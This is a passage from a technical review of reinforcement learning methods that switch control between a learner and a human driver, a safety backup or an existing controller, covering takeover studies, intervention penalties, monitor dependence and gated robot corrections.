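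The researchers trained the machine on roads that started without traffic, where it is close to optimal. A formula simulates the human driver by adding random noise to the cost of each of the three cells ahead and steering to the cell with the lowest result. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, as in the single-team test, the simulated human picks grass over clear road about 24 percent of the time, but picks a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 choices. The test therefore assumes that the human has an advantage in traffic, since the simulated human is careless about small costs but very reliable about large ones, and the machine's training gave it little or no experience of other cars.

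Over 20,000 runs, the algorithm learned to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and to switch to the human as traffic grew. Its regret was similar to that of UCRL2, as the theory suggests. With ten teams, whose human drivers had different amounts of noise, and 5,000 runs per team, its regret was significantly lower than UCRL2's. It also had lower regret in RiverSwim, a standard test with six states, including in one experiment with 100 teams.

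Balazadeh and colleagues tested one setting in which human control and switching had no cost, and another in which human control cost 0.2 per step and each switch cost 0.1. The algorithm switched to the human in heavy traffic more often in the first setting. It still switched to the human in traffic in the second, which is unsurprising because hitting a car costs 50 times as much as a step of human control. Both costs rose together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. It is also not a demanding test of the switching rule, because the traffic level changes from one row to the next with a probability of only 1 or 2 percent and stays the same throughout most runs.

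### How people drive after a takeover

The model assumes that a person who has just taken control drives exactly like one who has been driving for an hour, but experiments with people contradict this.

In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 drivers in emergency takeovers on a rig that combined real hardware with a simulated road. The drivers hardly steered in the first second. They oversteered from about two to six seconds and became stable after that. Skilled drivers took less time than novices to get an overview of the road.

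Recovery can take much longer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane, for over five minutes after taking control. Practice doesn't necessarily help. In the simulator experiment of *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers held their speed less steadily after resuming control than in ordinary manual driving, and the difference persisted over 12 overtaking manoeuvres.

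A handover can also improve the driving that follows. In *Adaptive automation*, a lane-centring system took over whenever the driver looked away from the road. Drivers kept to their lane better even when they were steering, perhaps because the system had left the car in the middle of the lane, or because they felt more at ease with a backup.

Drivers also vary in how long they take to respond to a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, and results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The studies recommend giving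 drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, but a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two vehicles issued the takeover request only about half a second before leaving their lane.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can predict these first seconds. In a full-size simulator, 41 young drivers each took over 32 times from a car approaching roadworks at 100 km/h, in most cases after watching a video, playing a game or reading. By the paper's figures, more than a quarter of the takeovers ended in a collision. One model continually updated its estimates of the driver's perception, sensitivity to approaching obstacles and reaction delay. It predicted 89.5 percent of a sample of 200 collisions at least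 half a second ahead, compared with 41.5 percent for a model of a rational driver. At two seconds ahead, the figures were 58.5 percent and zero. The rational model included neither the updating nor any human limitations, so the gap is not due to updating alone. Because the sample contained only collisions, it cannot show how often the models would raise false alarms.

Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their guarantees still hold if a driver's policy also depends on who drove the previous step. The learner then keeps separate confidence sets for a driver who has just taken over. This accounts only for the first step after a handover. If a driver takes several steps to recover, the state must include the time since the handover, which adds states and slows learning.

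The effect on the best policy can be large. In the earlier example, if each step lasts one second and the human saves nothing during the first six seconds but still costs 0.5 per step, the shortest worthwhile handover rises from 3 steps to 11, longer than an entire run in the simulation. A larger fixed switching cost could represent the average loss, but oversteering does little harm on an empty road and a great deal in heavy traffic, where the learned policy hands control to the human.

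### Later work on switching

Balazadeh and colleagues name tests with real people as future work and leave open whether the human should be able to take control unasked. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) allow unrequested takeovers in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. In their theory, a human who decides to take over this way actually does so with probability p, but the takeover cost h applies either way. Intervening is therefore worthwhile only if human control would save at least h/p. With h = 2, the threshold is 2.5 for an attentive operator (p = 0.8) and 5 for a distracted one (p = 0.4). They tested the theory on a simulated drone but have not yet measured p in real operators. *Flip-Team* (2026) applies the same theory to a simulated car, where switching reduced the worst-case cost by about 19 percent compared with leaving the machine in control.

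*AutoIntervene* (2026), a system for robots, limits handovers without penalizing them. It uses separate thresholds for taking control from the robot's learned policy and for giving it back, and control changes only after several consecutive checks agree. This prevents brief fluctuations from causing handovers, but urgent handovers must wait for the same number of checks.

Other researchers have made the handover gradual. In experiments with human drivers, *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) adjusted the driver's share of control according to how well they were following the intended path. The car strayed less and the driver worked less than with a fixed-length transition. But simply averaging the two drivers' commands is a poor way to share control, because if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average sends the car straight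 into it. In the simulations of *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), which hands control from a human to a machine, averaging was less safe than an abrupt switch.

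## Safety interventions: who pays when a backup takes over

In a safety system, the learner is the default policy and does the task, often while still exploring. The alternative is a backup policy, such as a controller that brakes a robot or levels a drone, which keeps the machine safe but usually makes little progress on the task. A meta-controller lets the backup take over when the learner is about to do something dangerous.

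A designer can apply a penalty for these takeovers to either the component that decides when to intervene or the learner. Penalizing the component makes it intervene only when the danger is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If the penalty applies to the learner, training pushes it to avoid situations that trigger the backup.

### DESTA: charging the safety agent

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, apply impulse control, the framework behind LICRA, to safety. They compare their system to a reflex that overrides an animal's normal behaviour in an emergency. A *task agent* maximises the discounted sum of task rewards,

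E Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t),

where a_t is the action that reaches the environment, whichever agent chose it. A *safety agent* has no interest in the task and maximises

E Σ γ^t [−L(s_t, a_t) − c·i_t],

where L measures safety violations, i_t is 1 if the safety agent intervenes at step t and 0 otherwise, and c is a fixed charge.

At each step, the task agent proposes an action and the safety agent proposes a replacement. The safety agent's intervention policy, which acts as the meta-controller, picks one of the two. The environment returns a task reward and a safety cost. The task agent learns from the reward, and the safety agent learns from the cost plus any charge. As with LICRA, the paper's text includes the proposals in this policy's input, but its pseudocode includes only the state. The difference matters more for safety, because a policy given only the state cannot block a dangerous proposal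 and allow a harmless one in the same situation. It has to rely on what the task agent usually does there.

The usual threshold rule now applies to the expected safety cost, so the charge sets how much risk the system tolerates. In Frozen Lake, a grid task, the charge was 0.1 and each visit to a dangerous square cost 10. Ignoring discounting and later overrides, intervening is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such visit per hundred interventions. In a route-finding task, the charge was 5 and a violation cost 100, so by the same calculation the threshold was one violation prevented per twenty interventions.

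The convergence theorems resemble LICRA's and take the task agent's policy as given, so they are better suited to a safety agent added to a finished policy than to two agents that learn together. They do not guarantee any particular level of safety. Mguni and colleagues found that learning the intervention policy by comparing value estimates was unstable, so in practice they trained it with a standard algorithm.

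In the route-finding task, each step loses 5 points and reaching the goal earns 100. The shortest path crosses a zone where each stop has a 50 percent chance of a violation. DESTA learned the shortest safe route, which scores 70 points, faster than any of the six competing algorithms, most of which kept to the dangerous path. It also worked with ready-made task agents, including a shortest-path algorithm that ignored danger and a policy trained only on task reward, which became safe after training with DESTA. In Frozen Lake, the interventions clustered near the start, where a wrong first move led towards danger. DESTA had the lowest safety cost there and in a version of Lunar Lander that counts drifting too far sideways as a violation. Each task used a single value of the charge c, so the experiments do not show how the override rate changes with it.

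### SAILR: charging the learner

In SAILR, the system that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a rule decides when to intervene and the learner pays. The rule uses an estimate of risk, Q̄(s, a), which is roughly the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the learner takes action a now and the backup policy μ acts from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup acts immediately. The backup intervenes when

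Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

where η is a threshold between 0 and 1.

If η is 0.05, the backup takes over when an action carries a risk of 0.10 and the backup a risk of 0.01. It does not take over when the risks are 0.90 and 0.88, because doing so would lower the risk by only 0.02. A rule based on the action's risk alone would intervene in the second case and stop the learner from exploring for almost no gain in safety.

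Training repeats four steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm supplies a policy, which proposes actions.
2. The rule checks each proposal. Safe proposals go to the environment, and the backup replaces the others.
3. In the learner's data, the run ends at the first intervention, with a penalty. The learner receives no reward for anything the backup does afterwards.
4. The algorithm updates the policy from these data.

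After training, the learner acts without the backup. With a penalty of 1, its probability of failure is at most

Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ allows for risk estimates that are too low and ε measures how far the learner is from the best policy for the penalised problem. Its total reward falls short of any other policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the probability that the other policy would trigger the backup. If the best way to do the task passes through states where the rule intervenes, SAILR may never learn it.

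The safety guarantee requires a very small threshold. At the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99, the middle term is 100(σ + η), so once σ + η reaches 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in some experiments, but 0.08 and 0.2 in others. For the two larger thresholds, the only evidence of safety is experimental.

In one task, a simulated robot earned reward for circling at high speed but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. The backup policy was to brake. All three versions of SAILR beat the competing methods on reward and on safety both during and after training. In the other task, half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the other methods, and its final reward was comparable to that of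 constrained policy optimisation.

One version used a rule that predicted the runner's height only one step ahead. The runner never broke the limit in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed, probably because it could reach states in which every action triggered the backup. A learner may learn to enter such a state if it collects enough reward on the way. For example, if a step gives a reward of 1 and leads to an unavoidable intervention with a penalty of 1, discounted to 0.99 because it comes a step later, the path is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is better than no reward. When the runner trained with a rule that looked 16 steps ahead, it was consistently safe afterwards.

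In half-cheetah, larger penalties made the runner safer after training but lowered its reward. With the 16-step rule, any penalty above zero was enough for safety, while the one-step rule needed a fairly large one.

### The same charge in two places

Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge or by a longer path. Taking the ledge earns 3 more points of task reward, but without help the robot falls on half of its ledge trips. Each fall has a safety cost of 10, which the task reward doesn't include. One override per trip always prevents the fall and lets the robot continue.

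| Who pays | Charge per override | Path | Overrides per trip | Falls per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety agent | 1 | ledge | 1 | 0 |
| Safety agent | 6 | ledge | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner | 1 | ledge | 1 | 0 |
| Learner | 6 | longer path | 0 | 0 |

A charge of 6 per override eliminates overrides in both designs. If the safety agent bears the charge, it stops intervening because an override saves only 5 points on average, and the robot starts to fall. If the learner bears the charge, it stops using the ledge because the charge is more than the ledge earns, and the robot stays safe but gives up 3 points. A low override rate therefore indicates safety only if the learner bears the charge or a count of accidents confirms it.

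A safety agent rewarded only for safety loses nothing by taking control all the time and keeping the robot still. Even a small penalty for each override stops it from doing this where there is no danger. But penalizing the safety agent doesn't train the task agent to act safely. DESTA's task agent receives the ordinary task reward after an override, so it can go on proposing dangerous actions indefinitely. This does little harm as long as the safety agent stays in place, which is how DESTA is meant to run. SAILR removes the backup after training, so its learner has to learn to act safely without it.

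### Dependence on the backup

A learner that trains with a backup may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. *Run-time assurance* is a monitor that checks a controller's actions and corrects the unsafe ones. The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each agent with the monitor on and off. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to dock at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached.

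The results below are for agents trained with PPO and a monitor that simulates the backup's path from the next state. If that path would break a limit, the backup takes over.

| Task | Penalties in training | Success with monitor | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
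| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without penalties clearly depended on the monitor. Penalties reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always risks creating dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether a particular agent develops it.

An agent can also depend on a monitor even if its success rate barely changes without it. With a different monitor, which used a safe region defined in advance, agents trained without penalties docked in 85 percent of two-dimensional runs with the monitor and 83 percent without it. But the monitor corrected them on 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it they broke the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with penalties needed about one correction per run and broke the limit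 about once per run without the monitor, but they took twice as long to dock.

The penalty for interventions probably explains little of this improvement. In the docking tasks, agents lost 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit. At 242 interventions per run, the intervention penalty comes to 0.24 points, while the speed penalty comes to more than 24. Agents trained with penalties but no monitor also needed only about one correction per run when the monitor was later switched on. Training this way was consistently among the best set-ups across the study, but Hamilton and colleagues recommend a monitor with penalties when exploration itself has to be safe.

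Recording the backup's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum task, agents trained this way needed 28 corrections in 200 steps, and without the monitor they kept the pendulum within bounds for only 65 steps on average. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined safe region, they never docked.

#### How large the penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their *safety filter* searches for the smallest change to the learner's action that keeps the drone within its limits, rather than handing control to a separate policy. The learner's penalty is α times the squared size of that change, so it is close to zero for slight corrections and grows quickly for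 larger ones.

The maximum return in the simulation, before any penalties, was 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a weight of 1, the drone flew best with the filter and could barely do the task without it. At 10, it flew equally well on average with or without the filter, though its results without it varied widely. The drone therefore gained most of its independence from the filter while losing only 1.6 percent of the return. If the filter will always be present, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume, the lower weight is better. If the filter might fail, the higher weight helps maintain performance with little loss of return, but it does not ensure that the drone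 stays within its limits. Without the filter, drones from every training method broke their limits, although larger penalties made this less frequent.

With the filter, the drone broke its limits on 0.22 percent of training steps, compared with 83 percent when it trained with neither filter nor penalty. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, mainly because the filter solves an optimisation problem at each step. In flights with a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the best filter-trained controller scored 316.1, a controller trained with only a penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7, and the controller trained with neither scored 263.5. As in the docking study, a penalty alone provided most of the gain in final performance, while the filter mainly made training safer.

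### Fewer control updates under a backup

A backup can also let a learner try riskier strategies. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both a control input and how long to hold it before observing the system again. Long intervals reduce sensing, computing and communication, but an unstable machine can fall over between updates.

The monitor predicts the state at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted tilt is too large, a standard controller takes over and the interval drops to its minimum. The learner loses 100 points for each override and 1,000 if the machine leaves its permitted range. The rest of its reward, for stability and long intervals, is at most 18 points per step, so avoiding overrides takes priority over saving updates.

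To test the monitor's role, the researchers removed the override and its penalty together. The average interval between updates, in seconds, changed as follows:

| Machine | With override and penalty | Without either | Factor | Conventional timing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 1.45 | 0.202 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 1.84 | 0.212 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 1.27 | 0.080 |

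The interval shrank by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart and the drone also strayed further from their targets. Haroon and colleagues argue that the override lets the learner commit to long intervals during training, since a bad choice leads to a correction instead of a crash. The agents also had to vary their timing, as a conventional controller with a fixed interval close to their average lost control of all three machines within about 2.4 seconds.

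Because the experiment removed the override and the penalty together, it cannot show which of them mattered. A comparison with a penalty-only method offers a partial answer. This method used the same danger test but never overrode the learner, and it adjusted the size of the penalty during training. Its intervals were 21 to 52 percent shorter than the full system's, and on the drone it failed the danger test on up to 35 percent of steps. The override therefore seems to contribute something that a penalty does not, although the two penalties were not the same size. The study did not test an override without a penalty, so it cannot isolate the penalty's effect.

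The effect also disappeared in a harder task, which used a drone free to move in three dimensions and a different training algorithm. Removing the override and penalty roughly doubled the drone's tilt but did not shorten the interval, which was 0.302 seconds with them and about 0.310 without. The penalty-only method did as well as the full system in this task, and the learned policy never triggered the monitor in tests.

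A learner that avoids overrides in familiar conditions may still need the backup in others. When the researchers reduced the mass of the cart-and-pole system by 30 percent without retraining the learner, the monitor intervened on 14 percent of steps and the average interval fell by 37 percent, but the system remained stable. Testing only under training conditions would have made the backup seem unnecessary.

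The choice of learning algorithm also matters, though results conflict. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from a backup than SAC did. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the monitor, and its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the large, rare penalties, which suit algorithms that store and reuse past experience, whereas PPO discards its data after each update.

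### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

All the learners so far also receive a task reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose only feedback is a supervisor pressing an emergency stop. If the supervisor stops a spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground, the craft can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. RLIF, an existing method whose only objective is to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground.

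Each policy can be described by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the lowest rate fill one face of the polytope, which may be as small as a single corner. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face contains only the best policy. If the supervisor blocks only one bad action in one state, the face is very large and includes many policies that never do the task.

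Something else has to select a policy from that face. RLIF adds a bonus for randomness, which contains no information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues instead start from a prior policy π₀, usually one trained to imitate demonstrations, and penalise departures from it. Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), maximises

E Σ γ^t [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t))],

where φ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes and ω is the weight of the KL penalty. The learner therefore pays both for triggering interventions and for leaving its prior policy.

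For example, in a single decision near the ground, the prior might descend fast with probability 0.60, descend slowly with probability 0.35 and hover with probability 0.05. The supervisor always stops a fast descent and never stops the other two actions. A learner that avoids interventions and otherwise prefers randomness will descend slowly half the time and hover half the time. With a very small ω, RIFT also avoids the fast descent but keeps the prior's 7 to 1 ratio between the other two, so it descends slowly with probability 0.875.

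Over many steps, if any policy avoids interventions entirely, RIFT finds the one that departs least from the prior as ω approaches zero. For any ω above zero, RIFT's policy has an intervention rate no higher than the prior's, and strictly lower unless the prior's rate is already the minimum. In contrast, a bonus for randomness can raise the intervention rate if the bonus is too large.

The guarantee covers only interventions and doesn't ensure that RIFT succeeds at the task. If the prior mostly hovers and the supervisor never objects to hovering, RIFT will hover too. The method needs a prior that already contains useful information about the task and a supervisor who stops its worst mistakes. In the experiments, RLIF did well when the interventions conveyed a lot about the task and got worse as they conveyed less, while RIFT improved on its prior across a broad range of supervisors and landed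 the spacecraft.

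## Adding a learned controller to one that already works

Many machines already have a controller that does the whole job reliably, if not very well, whereas a backup policy only keeps the machine safe. Such a controller makes a good default policy because it keeps the machine working while the learner is still poor, and the learner needs to take over only where it can do better. The designer has to decide what determines when the learner may take over, and how far its actions may differ from the existing controller's.

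### Shadow mode

In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) train a learner alongside an existing controller, an arrangement they call *shadow mode*. Both propose an action at each step, but the machine executes only one. In the first version of the method, the learner chooses which one. It outputs a decision value between 0 and 1 along with its action, and the machine executes the learner's action if that value is above a threshold. Otherwise it executes the existing controller's action.

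The designer can add a deviation cost of λ times the distance between the actions that the learner and the existing controller propose. As written, the formula applies at every step, whichever action the system takes. The learner can't reduce this cost by handing control back, so unlike a fixed cost per override, it doesn't discourage overriding. It only pulls the learner's proposals towards the existing controller's actions.

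The second version has no decision value. It estimates the action value Q of both proposals, and the learner acts when

Q(s, learner's action) > Q(s, controller's action).

This is the threshold rule with a charge of zero. It has no λ to tune, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which are random at the start of training. The learner acted more often early in training under this rule than under the first one. This helps exploration in a simulation, but on a real machine it would give control to an untrained policy.

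The test was a simulated task in which a point crosses a square 10 units wide to reach a goal. It can move up to 1 unit per step in each direction, and 95 percent of runs have a wall somewhere in the square. The existing controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the wall is in the way. The learner earns 500 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. With this reward, a learner without shadow mode learned nothing.

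With the decision value but no deviation cost, the learner left everything to the existing controller, so the combination was no better than the controller alone. Adding a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions solved this problem. The deviation cost, with λ set to 2, also solved it, even when the learner had to come within 0.02 units of the goal. Penalizing deviation thus led to more useful deviations, probably because the penalty gives the learner something to imitate on steps where its own proposals aren't carried out, so its actions are sensible by the time it tries them. The deviation penalty is also small compared with the reward. Two moves can differ by at most 2.83 units, so ten steps of complete disagreement add up to a penalty of less than 57 points.

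Both versions ended up better than the existing controller, which still acted on more than 90 percent of steps. The learner took over mainly behind the wall. Using the decision value worked slightly better than comparing Q-values. These results come from five training runs per method, on a task where the existing controller has a single obvious weakness.

Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, had earlier tried a similar method on a real scale-model car that follows a lane by camera. Their learner may act only when it is fairly certain of its action and that action is close to the existing controller's. The test combines several recent steps because small steering differences can add up and take a car off the road. When the learner fails the test, the existing controller acts. The learner then trains on an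 invented record in which its own action led to the same next state but earned a lower reward, with a larger reduction the further apart the two actions were.

After 45 minutes of training, the car's average lap time had fallen from 13.5 seconds to 9.4. In a driving simulator, the learner did not surpass the existing controller, which had learned from an expert human driver. Unlike shadow mode, this method eventually gives the learner full control, which can reduce performance. With a simulated walking robot, almost 99 percent of the loss in reward relative to the existing controller came after the learner had taken over completely.

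### Blending the two actions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) mix the two actions instead of choosing one. Their method, RL-AR, computes

a = β(s) a_controller + (1 − β(s)) a_learner,

where the weight β(s) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. The existing controller uses model predictive control (MPC). It has an approximate model of the system, plans several steps ahead within safety limits, carries out the first step and then plans again.

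The weight β starts close to 1 in every state, so at first the blended action is almost entirely the MPC controller's. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates the value of the blended action in stored states and adjusts β in the direction that raises this value. Suppose the controller proposes 2 units of insulin and the learner proposes 4. At β = 0.95, the patient gets 2.1 units. If a larger dose has a higher estimated value, β falls, and at β = 0.5 the dose is 3 units.

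Blending is equivalent to a deviation cost. The average blended action minimises the squared distance from the learner's action plus β/(1 − β) times the squared distance from the controller's. This penalty weight is 19 at β = 0.95 and 1 at β = 0.5. RL-AR therefore has a deviation cost that varies by state and shrinks as the learner improves. If the learner finds the best policy, the best penalty weight is zero.

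Averaging the two controllers' actions carries the same risk as averaging two drivers' steering commands. RL-AR is less exposed to this risk than a fixed average because it sets β by the value of the blended action, but it still needs accurate value estimates.

The safety argument concerns states where the learner has little experience. Its value estimates there are likely to be too high, but β has had few updates and should still be close to 1. Tian and colleagues prove that the expected reward then differs from the MPC controller's by at most a constant times (1 − β) times the distance between the two actions. This limits the lost reward but not the probability of an accident. The constant also grows with the number of states, so it gives no usable figure for a continuous quantity such as blood glucose. In addition, the update to β doesn't measure how familiar a state is, and in a neural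 network, training on familiar states can also change β in unfamiliar ones. The evidence for safety is therefore mainly experimental.

The experiments simulate two models of blood glucose control, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon, along with a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. In each, the MPC controller's model has the wrong parameters. A run fails if the system leaves the safe range. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training runs.

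| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Pole on cart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPC alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPC plus unrestricted correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The MPC controller never failed either, so RL-AR gets much of its safety from its default. The third row shows that the weight matters too, since that method starts from the same controller but adds unrestricted learned corrections. After training, RL-AR earned clearly more reward than MPC in all four tasks. It also beat SAC in three of them and roughly matched it in the fourth.

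RL-AR is safe only if its default policy is safe. Tian and colleagues varied the simulated patient, and RL-AR failed only when two parameters were both three-eighths or less of their values in the MPC controller's model. That inaccurate model caused all of the failures, and RL-AR recovered once the learner had adapted enough to correct it. On a real patient, this recovery would come too late. Tian and colleagues have tested RL-AR only in simulation.

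### A running allowance for deviation

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, aim for a guarantee that holds from the first step of the first run. They call the existing controller the policy prior. The learner maximises reward, while a separate cost, such as the delay to computing jobs, must satisfy

J_h ≤ (1 + λ) J_h(prior) + hb

at every step h. J_h is the learner's total cost so far, J_h(prior) is what the prior's would have been, and λ and b set the tolerance. For example, with λ = 0.5 and b = 1, if the prior would have run up a cost of 20 by step 4, the learner may run up 34.

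The difficulty is that once the learner has left the prior's path, nobody can observe what the prior's cost would have been. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case. They define Γ as the most that one unit of deviation now can add to the total cost, including the cost of later steps. The learner's action must then satisfy

Γ × (distance from the prior's action) ≤ D,

where D is the current allowance. If the learner proposes something further away, the algorithm substitutes the nearest permitted action. The allowance starts at λε + b, where ε is the lowest possible cost of a step. It then grows by the same amount at every step and shrinks by Γ times the distance just used.

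Suppose, with invented values, that the allowance grows by 2 per step and that Γ is always 4. A learner that follows the prior for two steps can then make a large departure on the third:

| Step | Allowance | Largest permitted deviation | Deviation taken | Allowance used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | | |

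A learner that deviates by 0.5 at every step also reaches a total of 1.5 after three steps, but it never has more than 0.5 available in any one step.

The algorithm also calculates a second allowance from the costs it has observed, and uses the larger of the two. Let λ = 0.5, ε = 2 and b = 1, which gives the growth of 2 per step. If the learner follows the prior on the first step and that step costs 10, the algorithm can use 10 as the prior's cost instead of the lower bound of 2. The second allowance is then 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7, so the allowance at step 2 is 7 instead of 4, and the learner may deviate by 1.75.

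Deviations within the limit carry no penalty, so the learner has to work out when they are most useful. A learner trained with the limit always lost less reward than one trained without it and restricted afterwards.

The guarantee requires the designer to know limits on how sharply the costs, the system's next state and the prior's actions can change, and on how long a small disturbance persists under the prior. If the designer overestimates these limits, the guarantee still holds, but the learner has less freedom. Underestimating them would invalidate the guarantee. Some loss of reward is also unavoidable when the best policy is very different from the prior.

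Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated data centre that schedules computing jobs, using real records of renewable generation in California and of demand for cloud computing. The prior minimises a cost for unfinished work and ignores energy and revenue. Its average cost was 27.9, compared with 2,070 for a learner trained only to maximise reward. A learner constrained to meet the cost limit only on average broke the step-by-step limit in 27.5 percent of cases at λ = 2 and 58.6 percent at λ = 6. With the allowance there were no violations, even when an untrained, random policy made the proposals.

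That last result shows that the guarantee depends little on learning, but the random policy also earned very little reward. The limits were also loose. At λ = 2, the learner may incur up to three times the prior's cost, plus b for each step.

### Gated corrections to a frozen robot policy

Robots often learn a task by imitating demonstrations. The resulting policy may do most of the task well but fail at a short, precise part, such as fitting a peg into a hole. Retraining the whole policy could spoil what already works, so researchers freeze it and add a learned correction to its actions. A *gate*, or meta-controller, sets the correction to zero when it isn't needed.

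Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested such a system, called ARC, on a real humanoid robot. For each task, a person watched about eight to ten runs of the frozen policy and nudged the arm when it was going wrong. ARC uses these nudges in two ways:

- The gate learns to recognise the five moments just before a person stepped in. It then opens when it predicts that a person would soon intervene.
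- The corrections may use only two or three combinations of the arm's seven joints, which account for at least 96 percent of the squared size of the human nudges. The typical size of those nudges also limits the corrections.

Reinforcement learning then finds corrections that make the task succeed, with a penalty that favours small ones. A gate trained on the moments before the human corrections opened in all ten runs without a person, while one trained on moments during the corrections opened in none, probably because the person had already changed the situation in its training data.

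| Task | Frozen policy | Gate with imitated corrections | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Overall success rose from 33 to 75 percent. The system in the middle column used the same gate but copied the human nudges, and it did no better overall than the frozen policy. A good gate is therefore not enough if the corrections are poor. Singh and colleagues did not test ARC with the gate always open, so the trials don't show how much the gate contributes. The gate was selective, staying open for 8.5 percent of the robot's practice time in the marker task and 21.3 percent in the cup task. It recognised only 17 of 36 human interventions that it had not seen in training.

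*TacPilot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses touch sensors to correct a frozen policy that relies on vision. It has one gate for the arm's movement and another for the gripper, and it learns both the gates and the corrections by imitating an expert, without reinforcement learning. Each gate is trained to open when the expert's command differs from the frozen policy's by more than 2 percent of the largest permitted correction. On a command scale from −1 to 1, movement corrections can be at most 0.25, while gripper corrections can be up to 2, enough to reverse the command completely.

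In a simulated task, the robot had to stand a cylinder upright and let go of it. TacPilot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, the frozen policy in 15, and a system that always applied touch corrections in 21. But that system was also trained differently and lacked a rule that helps TacPilot release the object, so Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the gates alone.

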